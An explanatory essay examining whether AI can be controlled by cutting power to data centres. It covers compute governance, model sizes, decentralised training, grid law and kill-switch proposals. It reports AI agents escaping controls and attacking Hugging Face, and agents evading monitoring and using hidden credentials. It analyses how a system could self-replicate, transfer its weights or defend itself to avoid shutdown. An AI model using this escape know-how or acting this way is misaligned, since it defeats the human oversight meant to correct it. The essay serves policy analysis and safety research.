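# The claim that AI is easy to control because it needs giant data centres

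## The argument and where it comes from

Many people respond to warnings about dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) by arguing that advanced AI runs in enormous data centres that need electricity, so anyone worried about a misbehaving system can have its power cut. The most capable current AI models, which researchers call frontier models, do depend on large quantities of specialised hardware, and a serious school of AI policy builds on this fact. People disagree about how much control this dependence on hardware gives them.

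### Data centres, training and running a model

A data centre is a building full of computers with its own power supply, cooling and network links. An AI data centre holds AI chips, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, which are built for the arithmetic that AI models need. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes facilities as large as several football fields, which cost up to several billion dollars and need complicated permits and power allocation before construction. Its example is a Microsoft site in Iowa, of the type that produced OpenAI's GPT-4. The site probably had a power capacity above 100 megawatts, and by one estimate only around 140 data centres of that class existed in 2023.

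The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training is the long computation that produces a model. Software passes vast amounts of data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Inference means running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and suitable chips can run the model.

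Training takes more compute (computing power, meaning both the chips and the work they do) than any other stage of developing a model. Developers usually put the chips for training close together because communication over long distances wastes time. Once a model is trained, a company with millions of customers needs a great many chips because it runs many copies of the model at once, but a single copy needs relatively few.

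"AI needs giant data centres" can mean that people need one to make a frontier model, or that a finished model can run only in one. The first reading has much better support, but proposals to stop a dangerous system by unplugging it usually depend on the second.

### Who has made the claim

The idea of controlling machines by switching them off goes back to the beginnings of the field. In a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951, "Can Digital Computers Think?", the mathematician Alan Turing mentioned the possibility of keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes the whole passage, in which Turing said that even if people could do this, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He went on to call the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". In another BBC talk that year, he expected machines to outstrip human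 powers quickly and, at some stage, to take control. Turing's nephew, Sir John Turing, has since flatly rejected the idea that people could pull the plug. He told Information Age, in *Alan Turing’s nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence*, that computers sit on redundant, distributed networks, and that a system able to spread itself around the world has no single plug to pull.

Recent versions are blunter. A post on X in September 2026 said, "AI runs on electricity. We can unplug it." President Trump has said of robots that we "always have something to stop them", and imagined "a little gear" that would do it. He did not mention data centres. His remark appears in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an article on kill switches, the emergency means of stopping an AI system. Its reporters disagreed that stopping AI is so simple. A company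 can turn off individual servers, they wrote, but strong AI systems run across many computers, and "there's no single plug to pull".

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy who has studied information technology for four decades, has put the claim in academic form. Mueller argues against the fear of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a machine that matches or exceeds human intelligence in every area. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024) introduced a first version of the paper, which attributed that fear to three fallacies: that a machine can have general intelligence of the human kind, that it would have human motives such as self-preservation, and that superior calculation would bring unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions. The finished paper, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), appeared in the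 *Journal of Cyber Policy*.

The argument about data centres falls under the third fallacy. Mueller says that to escape human control, an AI would need physical capabilities, such as robots to do its bidding, as well as a power source and the infrastructure to maintain itself. Georgia Tech, Mueller's university, summarises the point by saying that a mere data centre has none of these and would need human intervention. Mueller adds that engineers can correct a misdirected system. In a boat-racing video game, an AI learned to circle the course because this scored more points than beating its rivals. Mueller attributes this to a flaw in the reward structure, which programmers can fix.

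The point about upkeep is correct for an AI with no human help, since somebody has to replace failed parts and keep the electricity on. But companies pay people to do this work, and they would still maintain a system that harmed outsiders while earning them money. Repair also depends on somebody noticing the fault while it is still small, as in the boat race.

Mueller's statement that AI does not act autonomously "right now" is also out of date. Axios reports that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their intended controls at OpenAI and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI overhauled its emergency response afterwards.

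### The argument in five premises

None of these speakers sets out every step. Written in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Dangerous AI can run only in giant facilities.
2. These facilities are few, visible and within reach of the authorities.
3. People would notice the danger in time.
4. Someone would have the power and the means to switch the facilities off.
5. Those who could do so would be willing to bear the cost.

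If all five premises hold, control is easy. The post on X goes straight from electricity to the conclusion. Mueller argues for something close to the first premise and assumes the third and fourth in the remark about reprogramming. Turing granted the fourth for the sake of argument.

A person can find each premise plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. In practice the premises affect one another. Officials can order a shutdown on weak evidence if it would do little harm, which makes up for a late or doubtful warning. If it would do a lot of harm, they will wait for proof, and the wait will use up the time assumed in the third premise. And if the first premise is false, it hardly matters how visible the giant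 facilities are.

### Compute governance

The first two premises have expert support. Compute governance is policy that monitors or restricts AI through the chips and data centres it needs. Its fullest statement is by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from universities, research institutes and OpenAI. They start from the inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute, with human talent behind all three. Data and algorithms are information, which people can easily copy and governments struggle to restrict. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make compute a good target for regulation.

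Compute is *detectable*, because frontier work takes thousands of chips in large buildings that use a lot of power. It is *excludable*, because whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, crudely by disconnecting it from the network or the power supply. This is a more careful version of the popular argument about pulling the plug. Compute is *quantifiable*, because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and communication bandwidth, whereas nobody has a good measure of talent. It also has a *concentrated supply chain*. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU design when the paper was written.

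Regulators could use these properties to improve *visibility*, by requiring cloud companies and AI developers to report large training runs or by keeping an international register of chips. They could also change the *allocation* of compute to favour beneficial projects or alter the overall pace of progress. For *enforcement*, the paper discusses physical limits on how many chips can work together, chips that an authority could restrict remotely, and a rule that several parties must consent before a risky training run. Not all the authors favour these measures, and they warn that some still need fundamental research.

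They also concede that controlling AI through data centres has limits and risks. Some data centres may be underground or inside other industrial sites, although nobody had demonstrated this for AI supercomputers. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it, and most data centres mix AI with other work. Better algorithms and hardware reduce the compute that a given capability requires. Some specialised models may be dangerous but need little compute, and controls give companies and states a reason to evade them. Badly designed controls could also threaten privacy and concentrate power.

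The concession that most damages the unplugging argument concerns finished models. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, but they rate trained models "low" on detectability and quantifiability and "medium" on excludability. Individual copies run on so little compute that it is extremely difficult to find the computers they are on. Developers may also publish the weights for anyone to download, or thieves may steal them. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on the use of models cannot by themselves prevent the most severe harms, and that governments must also regulate development. Their case for compute is therefore strongest before a dangerous model exists, when somebody is still assembling the chips to train it, whereas the popular argument relies on those chips after the model is already running.

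### Off switches that nobody has built

Some of the people most worried about AI want to create the off switch that the popular argument assumes already exists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards human extinction as the likely result of current AI development, proposes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure with which the world could halt frontier AI on demand. The halt might last decades. Barnett and Scher think everyone should agree that humanity ought to have this ability, whatever they believe about the risk, because the same infrastructure would help against terrorism and geopolitical instability.

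The plan relies on premises 1 and 2. One of its main methods is controlling specialised chips, and Barnett and Scher note that frontier training currently takes many thousands of them, but that this could change. They treat the rest as unsettled, and their agenda of about 400 research questions includes which features an effective switch needs, which compute governments must monitor once a halt begins, and what a suitable emergency plan would look like. They mark the plan "difficult to implement" in their comparison of strategies.

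A "Compute Pause Button" has a narrower purpose. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want to prevent training runs above an agreed amount of computation. Proposals of this kind often cite 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations by which engineers measure a training run, as an initial ceiling. The button has three parts, and its designers compare them to the legs of a tripod:

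- technical limits in the hardware, such as caps on computation and licences without which chips stop working;
- a system for tracing chips from the factory to the user;
- legal force, through export controls and production quotas.

Someone must then write and enforce the rules, verify compliance, and keep lowering the ceiling as better algorithms achieve more with less computing power. The paper explicitly does not assume political will, institutional readiness or technical maturity, and it argues that engineers must build the button before dangerous systems become ungovernable.

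The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had already proposed one component in 2024, AI chips that run only with valid authorisation. Versions of the technology exist, Axios reports, but they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round them, and countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge chip carried the mechanism.

Barnett and Scher favour a halt, and one of the Pause Button's authors belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. Advocates of a halt have good reason to present it as feasible, so their describing the switch as something still to be built is fairly good evidence that it does not exist yet.

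### What makes a system hard to unplug

Officials at the British Foreign Office once asked whether we could just unplug AI if it got too dangerous. Oliver Sourbut's *Can't we just unplug it?* is a write-up of the answer they were given. Other researchers study why an AI might resist being switched off, and the usual reason given is that a system often does better at its task if its operator cannot interrupt it. Sourbut instead lists six properties that make any system hard to stop, whether or not it has a will of its own.

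*Rapidity* and *imperceptibility* both bear on the third premise. A flash flood, for example, arrives too fast for anyone to react, and a treacherous coup succeeds because nobody sees the intention behind it. Researchers cannot currently read a model's aims reliably from its internal workings, so Sourbut takes the possibility of hidden aims seriously.

*Robustness* means that the system survives the loss of a part. Software engineers deliberately remove single points of failure and plan for someone pulling the power supply on some of their machines, so ordinary good engineering makes a system harder to shut down. *Defence* covers anything that might deter or defeat an attempted shutdown, from weapons and hacking to propaganda and legal protection. Either property could undermine the fourth premise even if the authorities knew exactly which system they wanted to stop.

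Large banks and energy systems are hard to switch off because of *dependence*. Doing so would hurt the people who rely on them, and those people will resist. This raises the question of who "we" are in "we can unplug it". Sourbut expected dependence to be the first obstacle to switching off AI, perhaps as much through emotional attachment as through economic need.

The last property, *expansionism*, covers replication, spread and growth, and can lead to the others. Sourbut's examples are invasive species and computer viruses. A system that copies itself gains redundancy, and its growth may go unnoticed at first and then become too fast to contain. Sourbut argues by analogy and does not estimate how likely any of this is for AI. Enough of any one of the six properties can make a system very hard to unplug. Software is easy to copy, and people may copy an AI system even if it does not copy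 itself. Sourbut writes that licensing and monitoring compute might offer some control over replication, but would probably come too late once a self-replicating system was at large.

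## How much computing power AI needs, and whether it must be in one place

### The largest sites

In November 2026 the largest known AI data centre was a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 in Tennessee is second, at about 946 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

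Epoch AI, a research group, finds these sites using satellite images, building permits and company announcements. It often infers a site's power from the cooling equipment visible outside, and thinks about 80 per cent of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. If a small group can do this from public evidence, a government certainly can. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find, though, and together they may use a lot of power.

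There are few giant AI data centres. Epoch AI's directory *AI Data Centers* listed 75 large sites in North America, Europe and Asia in August 2026. More are planned. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts over 350 projects, publicly announced since early 2021, for campuses of more than 100 megawatts. North America has 80 per cent of the power planned in the 2025 proposals. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its sample was in the United States and 15 per cent in China, although the sample covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

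Training is one reason for this growth. Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The leading site had about 100,000 of these in mid-2024, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected 1.4 million for Colossus 2 in 2026. If these trends continue, the largest training run could use around 2.5 million within two years. A building that held that many chips would be visible in satellite images.

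### What happens when developers lose chips

Chinese developers are a test of how much the hardware matters, because the United States restricts their access to the best AI chips. Some rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres until a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 required licences for large amounts of such computing power. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In the week Washington announced the rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

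A doubled interval is a substantial delay and supports the view that chips are a real bottleneck. But Moonshot's existing models keep working while new ones are delayed.

Developers can also get round a shortage through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that the growing use of distillation in China could undercut the chip restrictions. The Business Times reports that American companies have responded with better safeguards, which have helped to delay the next flagship model from Z.AI, a Chinese developer. Another way round a shortage is smuggling. Trade data suggest that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

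### One copy fits in one server

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. The main requirement is enough fast memory to hold the weights, and a short calculation gives the amount:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The parameters are the numbers in the model. Developers often store each one in two bytes, but many models work well with half a byte each. At that precision, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes.

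NVIDIA sells a server, the DGX B300, that has eight AI chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each, or 2.3 terabytes in total. That is enough to hold four copies of the trillion-parameter model. The server is less than half a metre high and about 90 centimetres deep, and it draws 14.5 kilowatts, roughly as much as five electric kettles.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3-NVFP4* (2026) is a download of about 1.6 terabytes because it keeps some parts of the model at a higher precision. NVIDIA tested it on eight B300 chips, where it took about 18 minutes to start. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report, describes running the model on two servers, each with eight of NVIDIA's earlier H200 chips. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* compresses most of the weights to two and a half bits each, so that the model fits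 on one such server.

New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts could power about 71,500 DGX B300 servers, not counting cooling. One copy of a very capable model therefore needs about 1/70,000 of the largest site's power. The server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and can't run from a household socket, but a university or a medium-sized company could keep one in an ordinary server room.

AI companies need huge data centres to serve their customers because each copy of a model can handle only a limited number of requests at once. The chips have to compute every word of every answer, and each conversation takes up memory in addition to the weights. NVIDIA's tested configuration handles at most 32 requests at a time. At that rate, a million simultaneous requests would need 31,250 servers and about 450 megawatts. Companies can improve on this by spreading the model over more chips and processing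 many requests together. Hyperstack, a cloud provider, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving Kimi K3 efficiently.

So whether the first premise holds depends on what the dangerous system is doing. If it has to run as a million fast copies, it needs large data centres, and cutting their power would shrink it drastically. If a few dozen copies can do the damage, it doesn't need giant sites. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had signed a deal to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). Moonshot disputes the documents behind the story. But 32 DGX-type servers could hold 32 copies of Kimi K3 and would draw less than half a megawatt. Epoch AI already has trouble finding sites that draw less than 100 megawatts.

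### The falling price of a given ability

An AI ability that is expensive today will probably be cheaper next year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI, reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, by the economist Tabarrok (2026), puts this decline at roughly 725-fold.

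The price of an answer depends on more than the chips and electricity it uses, so a 725-fold fall in price does not mean that either has fallen 725-fold. The price includes the seller's profit margin, which competition can reduce, and the cost of hardware, which falls as chips improve. It also assumes an efficient data centre that keeps its chips busy with many customers, so somebody running a single private copy may pay far more per question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices for a given performance fell five- to tenfold a year, but estimates that better algorithms account for only about threefold a year, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. Other studies that it cites range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Prices are clearly falling, but the rate is a poor basis for predicting how many chips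 a given ability will need.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) respond to the worry about falling costs by distinguishing two effects of using compute more efficiently. The *access effect* lets more people afford to train a model of a given ability. The *performance effect* lets everyone, including the companies with the most compute, get more from what they already have. The largest investors can therefore stay ahead and will usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones. This gives governments a warning period in which they can examine a new ability at a few large companies before it spreads.

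The reply works well if safety depends on who is ahead, for example if the best models can defend against weaker ones, but less well for a danger with a fixed threshold. If a model is skilled enough to help somebody make a biological weapon, it remains dangerous even if a better one exists elsewhere. Pilz, Heim and Brown themselves advise governments to prepare for a world in which dangerous abilities are widely available.

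### How soon the weights become public

The length of the warning period depends partly on how far the best open-weight models, which anyone may download, trail the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between the release of an open-weight model's weights and the earlier release of the first public closed model with the same score on a common index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

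Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI's capability index shows an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. That difference deserves some weight because developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally. The true lag may be closer to eight months than three, and longer if companies don't release their best models.

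Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Kimi K3 has the same number, so the server calculation also applies to K3.1 Pro. Smaller models need much less computing power. The best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

A company that finds a fault in a closed model can withdraw it, provided that nobody has stolen the weights. Once weights are public, nobody can withdraw them, because the model runs without contacting its maker and deleting the original leaves every other copy in place. For example, if Moonshot removed its own page for Kimi K3, the model would still be available from NVIDIA and QuantTrio, which both offer their own converted versions. NVIDIA's page shows 1,893 downloads in a month.

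Large data centres still matter for open-weight models, because somebody had to train those models and developers who rely on distillation need a stronger model to learn from. Shutting down frontier models would slow the developers who follow them, but those developers would still have the models they had already released.

### Training a model in several places

Even for training, the chips do not all have to be in one building. Distance slows conventional training because each group of chips works on a different batch of data, and after every step all the groups must combine their results before any can continue. For a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange involves about 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a link of one gigabit per second. If the computation for a step takes ten seconds, the chips spend most of their time waiting.

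DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, reduces the waiting by making the groups communicate less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues introduced it in *DiLoCo* (2023). It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the weights and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains alone for many steps, typically 500, and its weights drift away from the shared starting point.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The difference records what it has learned.
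4. The sites send one another these differences and average them.
5. An outer update moves the shared weights towards the sites' average result. It includes momentum, which means that it carries over part of the previous movement.
6. Every site copies the new shared weights and begins again.

The average in the fourth step is Δ = (1/*k*) × [(θ − θ₁) + … + (θ − θₖ)], where *k* is the number of sites, θ is the starting weights and θ₁ to θₖ are the local results. In the example above, the sites would now compute for 5,000 seconds and communicate for 160, so they would lose about 3 per cent of their time. Douillard and colleagues trained language models of up to 400 million parameters on eight groups of machines. The results matched those of conventional training and required 500 times less communication.

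Those models were tiny, and it was unclear whether the method would work at a useful size over the real internet. Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, tried it in 2024 with INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion parameters. Thirty independent providers contributed computers, which could join or leave during the run. Up to 14 servers on three continents worked at once, and their chips spent 83 to 96 per cent of the time computing. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of text, in the training data. INTELLECT-1 was trained on a trillion tokens, which gives about 6 × 10²² operations.

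Prime Intellect's later models are weaker evidence for decentralised training than their sizes suggest. The company trained INTELLECT-2 (2025), which has 32 billion parameters, on computers around the world, but it started from an existing model and added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. Much of that work is generating attempts, which distant computers can do with little communication. The company also started from an existing model for INTELLECT-3, which has 106 billion parameters, and trained it on a single cluster of 512 chips.

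In 2026, Covenant AI and its collaborators trained a larger model, Covenant-72B, from scratch. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using computers whose owners could join the run over the internet without anyone's permission. By the rule of thumb, the training took nearly 5 × 10²³ operations, about eight times as many as for INTELLECT-1 but only a twentieth of the 10²⁵ that proposals for a compute ceiling often cite.

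Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis of training over the internet estimated that the largest such runs used about a thousand times less computing power than frontier training. They were growing about 20-fold a year, and frontier runs about fivefold. If both rates held, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close in about five years. That is doubtful, because early growth from a small base is easy, whereas matching the frontier would require the equivalent of more than a million H100 chips from outside the companies that already own most of them. In the basic form of DiLoCo, every site must also hold the whole model, which rules out home computers for large models.

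The companies that do own the chips also have reason to spread training across sites, because a single location can supply only so much power. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023, and Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to work on one job. Data centres of this size are still easy to find. But if a training run can continue after losing a site, as INTELLECT-1 did when providers left, shutting down one site would only slow it, and officials would have to shut down every site to stop it.

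## Who could switch off a data centre, and how fast

Stopping an AI system is easy when the company that runs it controls the servers, has noticed a problem and wants to act. The company can cut the servers' power or network connection without asking anyone. In an interview for *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, calls a local cutoff switch "probably technically trivial". He believes local measures could be enough for the kinds of incident that have happened so far.

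In this easy case the fourth premise is true, and the speed of a shutdown depends mostly on the third premise, that people notice in time. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies need to decide in advance how to respond, and that a kill switch is hopeless without the right policies. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, pointed out that people may have to decide before they have all the information.

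Automating the decision to shut down would save time. After its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI set itself the goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. An automatic switch can act while the engineers are asleep, but somebody still has to choose what triggers it. If it is too sensitive, false alarms will keep interrupting customers and staff will be tempted to make it less sensitive, but if it is not sensitive enough, it will miss the incident it was built for.

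### Six ways to stop a system

The popular argument holds only if a shutdown would work even when the company can't or won't act. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab dated 28 October 2026, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could then stop the system quickly and within the law by cutting its electricity.

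The white paper covers US authority over the buildings where frontier models are in use, and leaves out international coordination and controls inside the models. It takes its definition of loss of control from RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Misuse and ordinary breakdowns are different because there is an owner whom officials can order to act.

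Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a six-rung ladder. In the table below, a deployer is a company that uses a developer's model, and a colocation operator rents out data-centre space to other companies.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
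| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect the system from the network or revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system has accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines that the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
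| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operators | Officials have to reach many private companies and can't afford to miss one, and their legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both |
| 6 | Disconnect the building from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the system uses computers abroad |

Grid disconnection comes last because it is the least precise response and the most costly. Officials would need it only if the higher-priority responses had failed, which Colgan and colleagues say could happen in four ways. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or it may be unable to act. The AI system may have turned the developer's monitoring and credentials against it. People may also take too long to agree that they have lost control.

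A capable system could cause several of these failures by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge, so six rungs give less protection than six independent chances of success would. There are already some warning signs on the first two rungs. Colgan and colleagues report that AI agents in testing may be able to get round monitoring, and have obtained and used credentials that their operators didn't know about.

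### What the law allows

Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the grid do not provide for the urgent disconnection of an industrial facility. They also do not cover the possibility that a program running in one building might harm people thousands of miles away.

If private companies refuse to act, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts. A judge could order the operator to shut the building down, which is the fourth rung. Ordering the operator makes practical sense because it controls the generators as well as the grid connection, whereas a utility controls only the connection. Court orders take time, however, and Heatmap notes that a system might copy itself elsewhere before one took effect.

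The white paper identifies five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of finding the computers running the system, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Finding the system may be the hardest of these problems for a small deployment. A single server may be enough to run it, and a utility cannot tell from its meters which server in a rented hall is doing so.

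Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency, and base their argument instead on a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. The law matters most in a case like that, where the evidence is disputed and the operator's lawyers are likely to fight the order. A shutdown would also do the most good then, since the system is still in a known place. If officials can act only once everybody agrees that there is a catastrophe, they will often act too late.

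Colgan and colleagues write that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device. Cutting the power is unlikely to work if a system can set itself up on other computers before people detect it and issue an order.

How fast a large model could move depends on its size and the speed of its network connection. NVIDIA's 1.6-terabyte version of Kimi K3 would take roughly three and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second, or about 20 minutes at ten. The system would also need a suitable server at the other end, which is a real obstacle for a model of that size. Still, a court would have to act unusually quickly to stop the transfer. An open-weight model may not need to be sent at all, because other people already have the file.

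### Backup power and the shock to the grid

Data centres have backup power to keep them running when the grid fails. If a utility disconnected one, its generators would start, much as they would in any other power failure.

Virginia has the densest cluster of data centres in the United States. In February 2025 a high-voltage line malfunctioned and data centres there switched automatically to their backup systems, according to PJ Media's *Another AI Nightmare for the Electrical Grid* (2026). It happened again in July 2026, when a power line went down outside Washington. ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* reports that 3.1 gigawatts of data-centre demand dropped off the grid in about 30 seconds. That was twice the size of a similar event in 2024, which would therefore have been about 1.5 gigawatts.

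All that demand disappeared from the grid because the data centres had switched to their own power supply. To stop the computers as well, someone would have to disable the on-site generators, or block fuel deliveries and wait for the generators to run out.

Some future sites may not depend on a utility. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reports that many builders have promised to generate their own electricity, though power plants take far longer to build than data centres. ZURB reports that Meta is funding at least a dozen gas plants. Anyone who wanted to cut the power to a site with its own plant would have to go to the plant's owner, who might also own the AI.

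The American government has some emergency powers over large users of electricity. In October 2026 it used them to prevent blackouts, authorising a power distributor to direct large customers to switch to their backup supplies if necessary, according to *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026). Switching to backup power relieves the grid but leaves the computers running, so it is no use against a dangerous AI.

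Sudden disconnection can also harm everyone else on the grid. Power stations have to match demand from moment to moment, so when a large customer disconnects, they briefly produce too much. In the July 2026 disturbance, lights flickered from the Washington area to Chicago, and ZURB says the grid took 11 minutes to settle. That grid, PJM, connects 13 states and serves 67 million customers. 404 Media attributes the flickering to a data centre disconnecting and doesn't mention a fault on a line. ZURB says the fault came first, which better fits the pattern of February 2025. According to PJ Media, only quick action by the grid operator prevented severe damage to generators and other equipment in the February 2025 event.

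This danger calls for care, but it probably doesn't rule out switching off a single data centre. The largest known campus, in New Carlisle, can draw about a third of the power that PJM lost in July, and its operator could reduce the load in steps. The danger is greater if officials have to disconnect many large sites at once because they don't know which ones the AI system is using.

Engineers and regulators are trying to make data centres less likely to disconnect from the grid. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, uses an investigation of the 2024 event to argue that mandatory "ride-through" rules are coming soon, which would require data centres to stay connected during brief disturbances. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, wants policy to cover how data centres behave on the grid as well as what they cost. Both writers are concerned with accidental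 disconnection, and these measures would not help anyone stop the computers on purpose.

### Narrow and broad switches

Cutting the power to a whole building is crude, and there are other things people could switch off. In November 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) set out the options in *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026). They start from industrial safety, where refineries and chemical plants have long had systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. An AI kill switch, they write, could act at several levels, from the chips and buildings to the software and the networks through which a system affects the world.

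Each level has an "intervention owner", the person or organisation with technical control over the switch, who is not necessarily the AI's developer. The owner can act narrowly or broadly. For example, they could block a single network address or break the connections between many addresses, and in a data centre they could disconnect one chip or the entire building. Broader actions may cause more disruption to people not involved in the incident.

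The right switch depends on what has gone wrong. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can block that person's address or access to the model without affecting other users. If an agent has escaped from a contained environment without its deployer's knowledge, officials may need to use several broad switches at once, which requires more coordination among their owners. Feldgoise and colleagues say that before giving an order, officials may need to know where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive way to stop it, who owns the switch and how to contact them, and how to check that the order has worked.

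A government could act much faster in an emergency if it had already answered some of those questions. It could list the switches and their owners, with telephone numbers, without any new technology. But officials would still not know where the system was, and the most precise switches are of little use without knowing that.

Nitzberg has suggested a switch that would give the authorities direct control. Hall reports that every data-centre chip would need to receive a message from them each minute, and would stop working if the message didn't arrive. The Center for a New American Security proposed similar chips with built-in authorisation. With Nitzberg's switch, officials would not need the operator's cooperation, and backup generators would make no difference. But an attacker or a technical fault that blocked the messages could stop every data centre that depended on them.

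### After a system has spread

All these switches work best while the system is in a known place. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers also proposed the global "Off Switch". In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, they judge that shutting down AI systems is "relatively technically straightforward" if the systems are contained in data centres. If a system has spread widely over other computers, such as personal ones, they don't know whether a shutdown is technically feasible.

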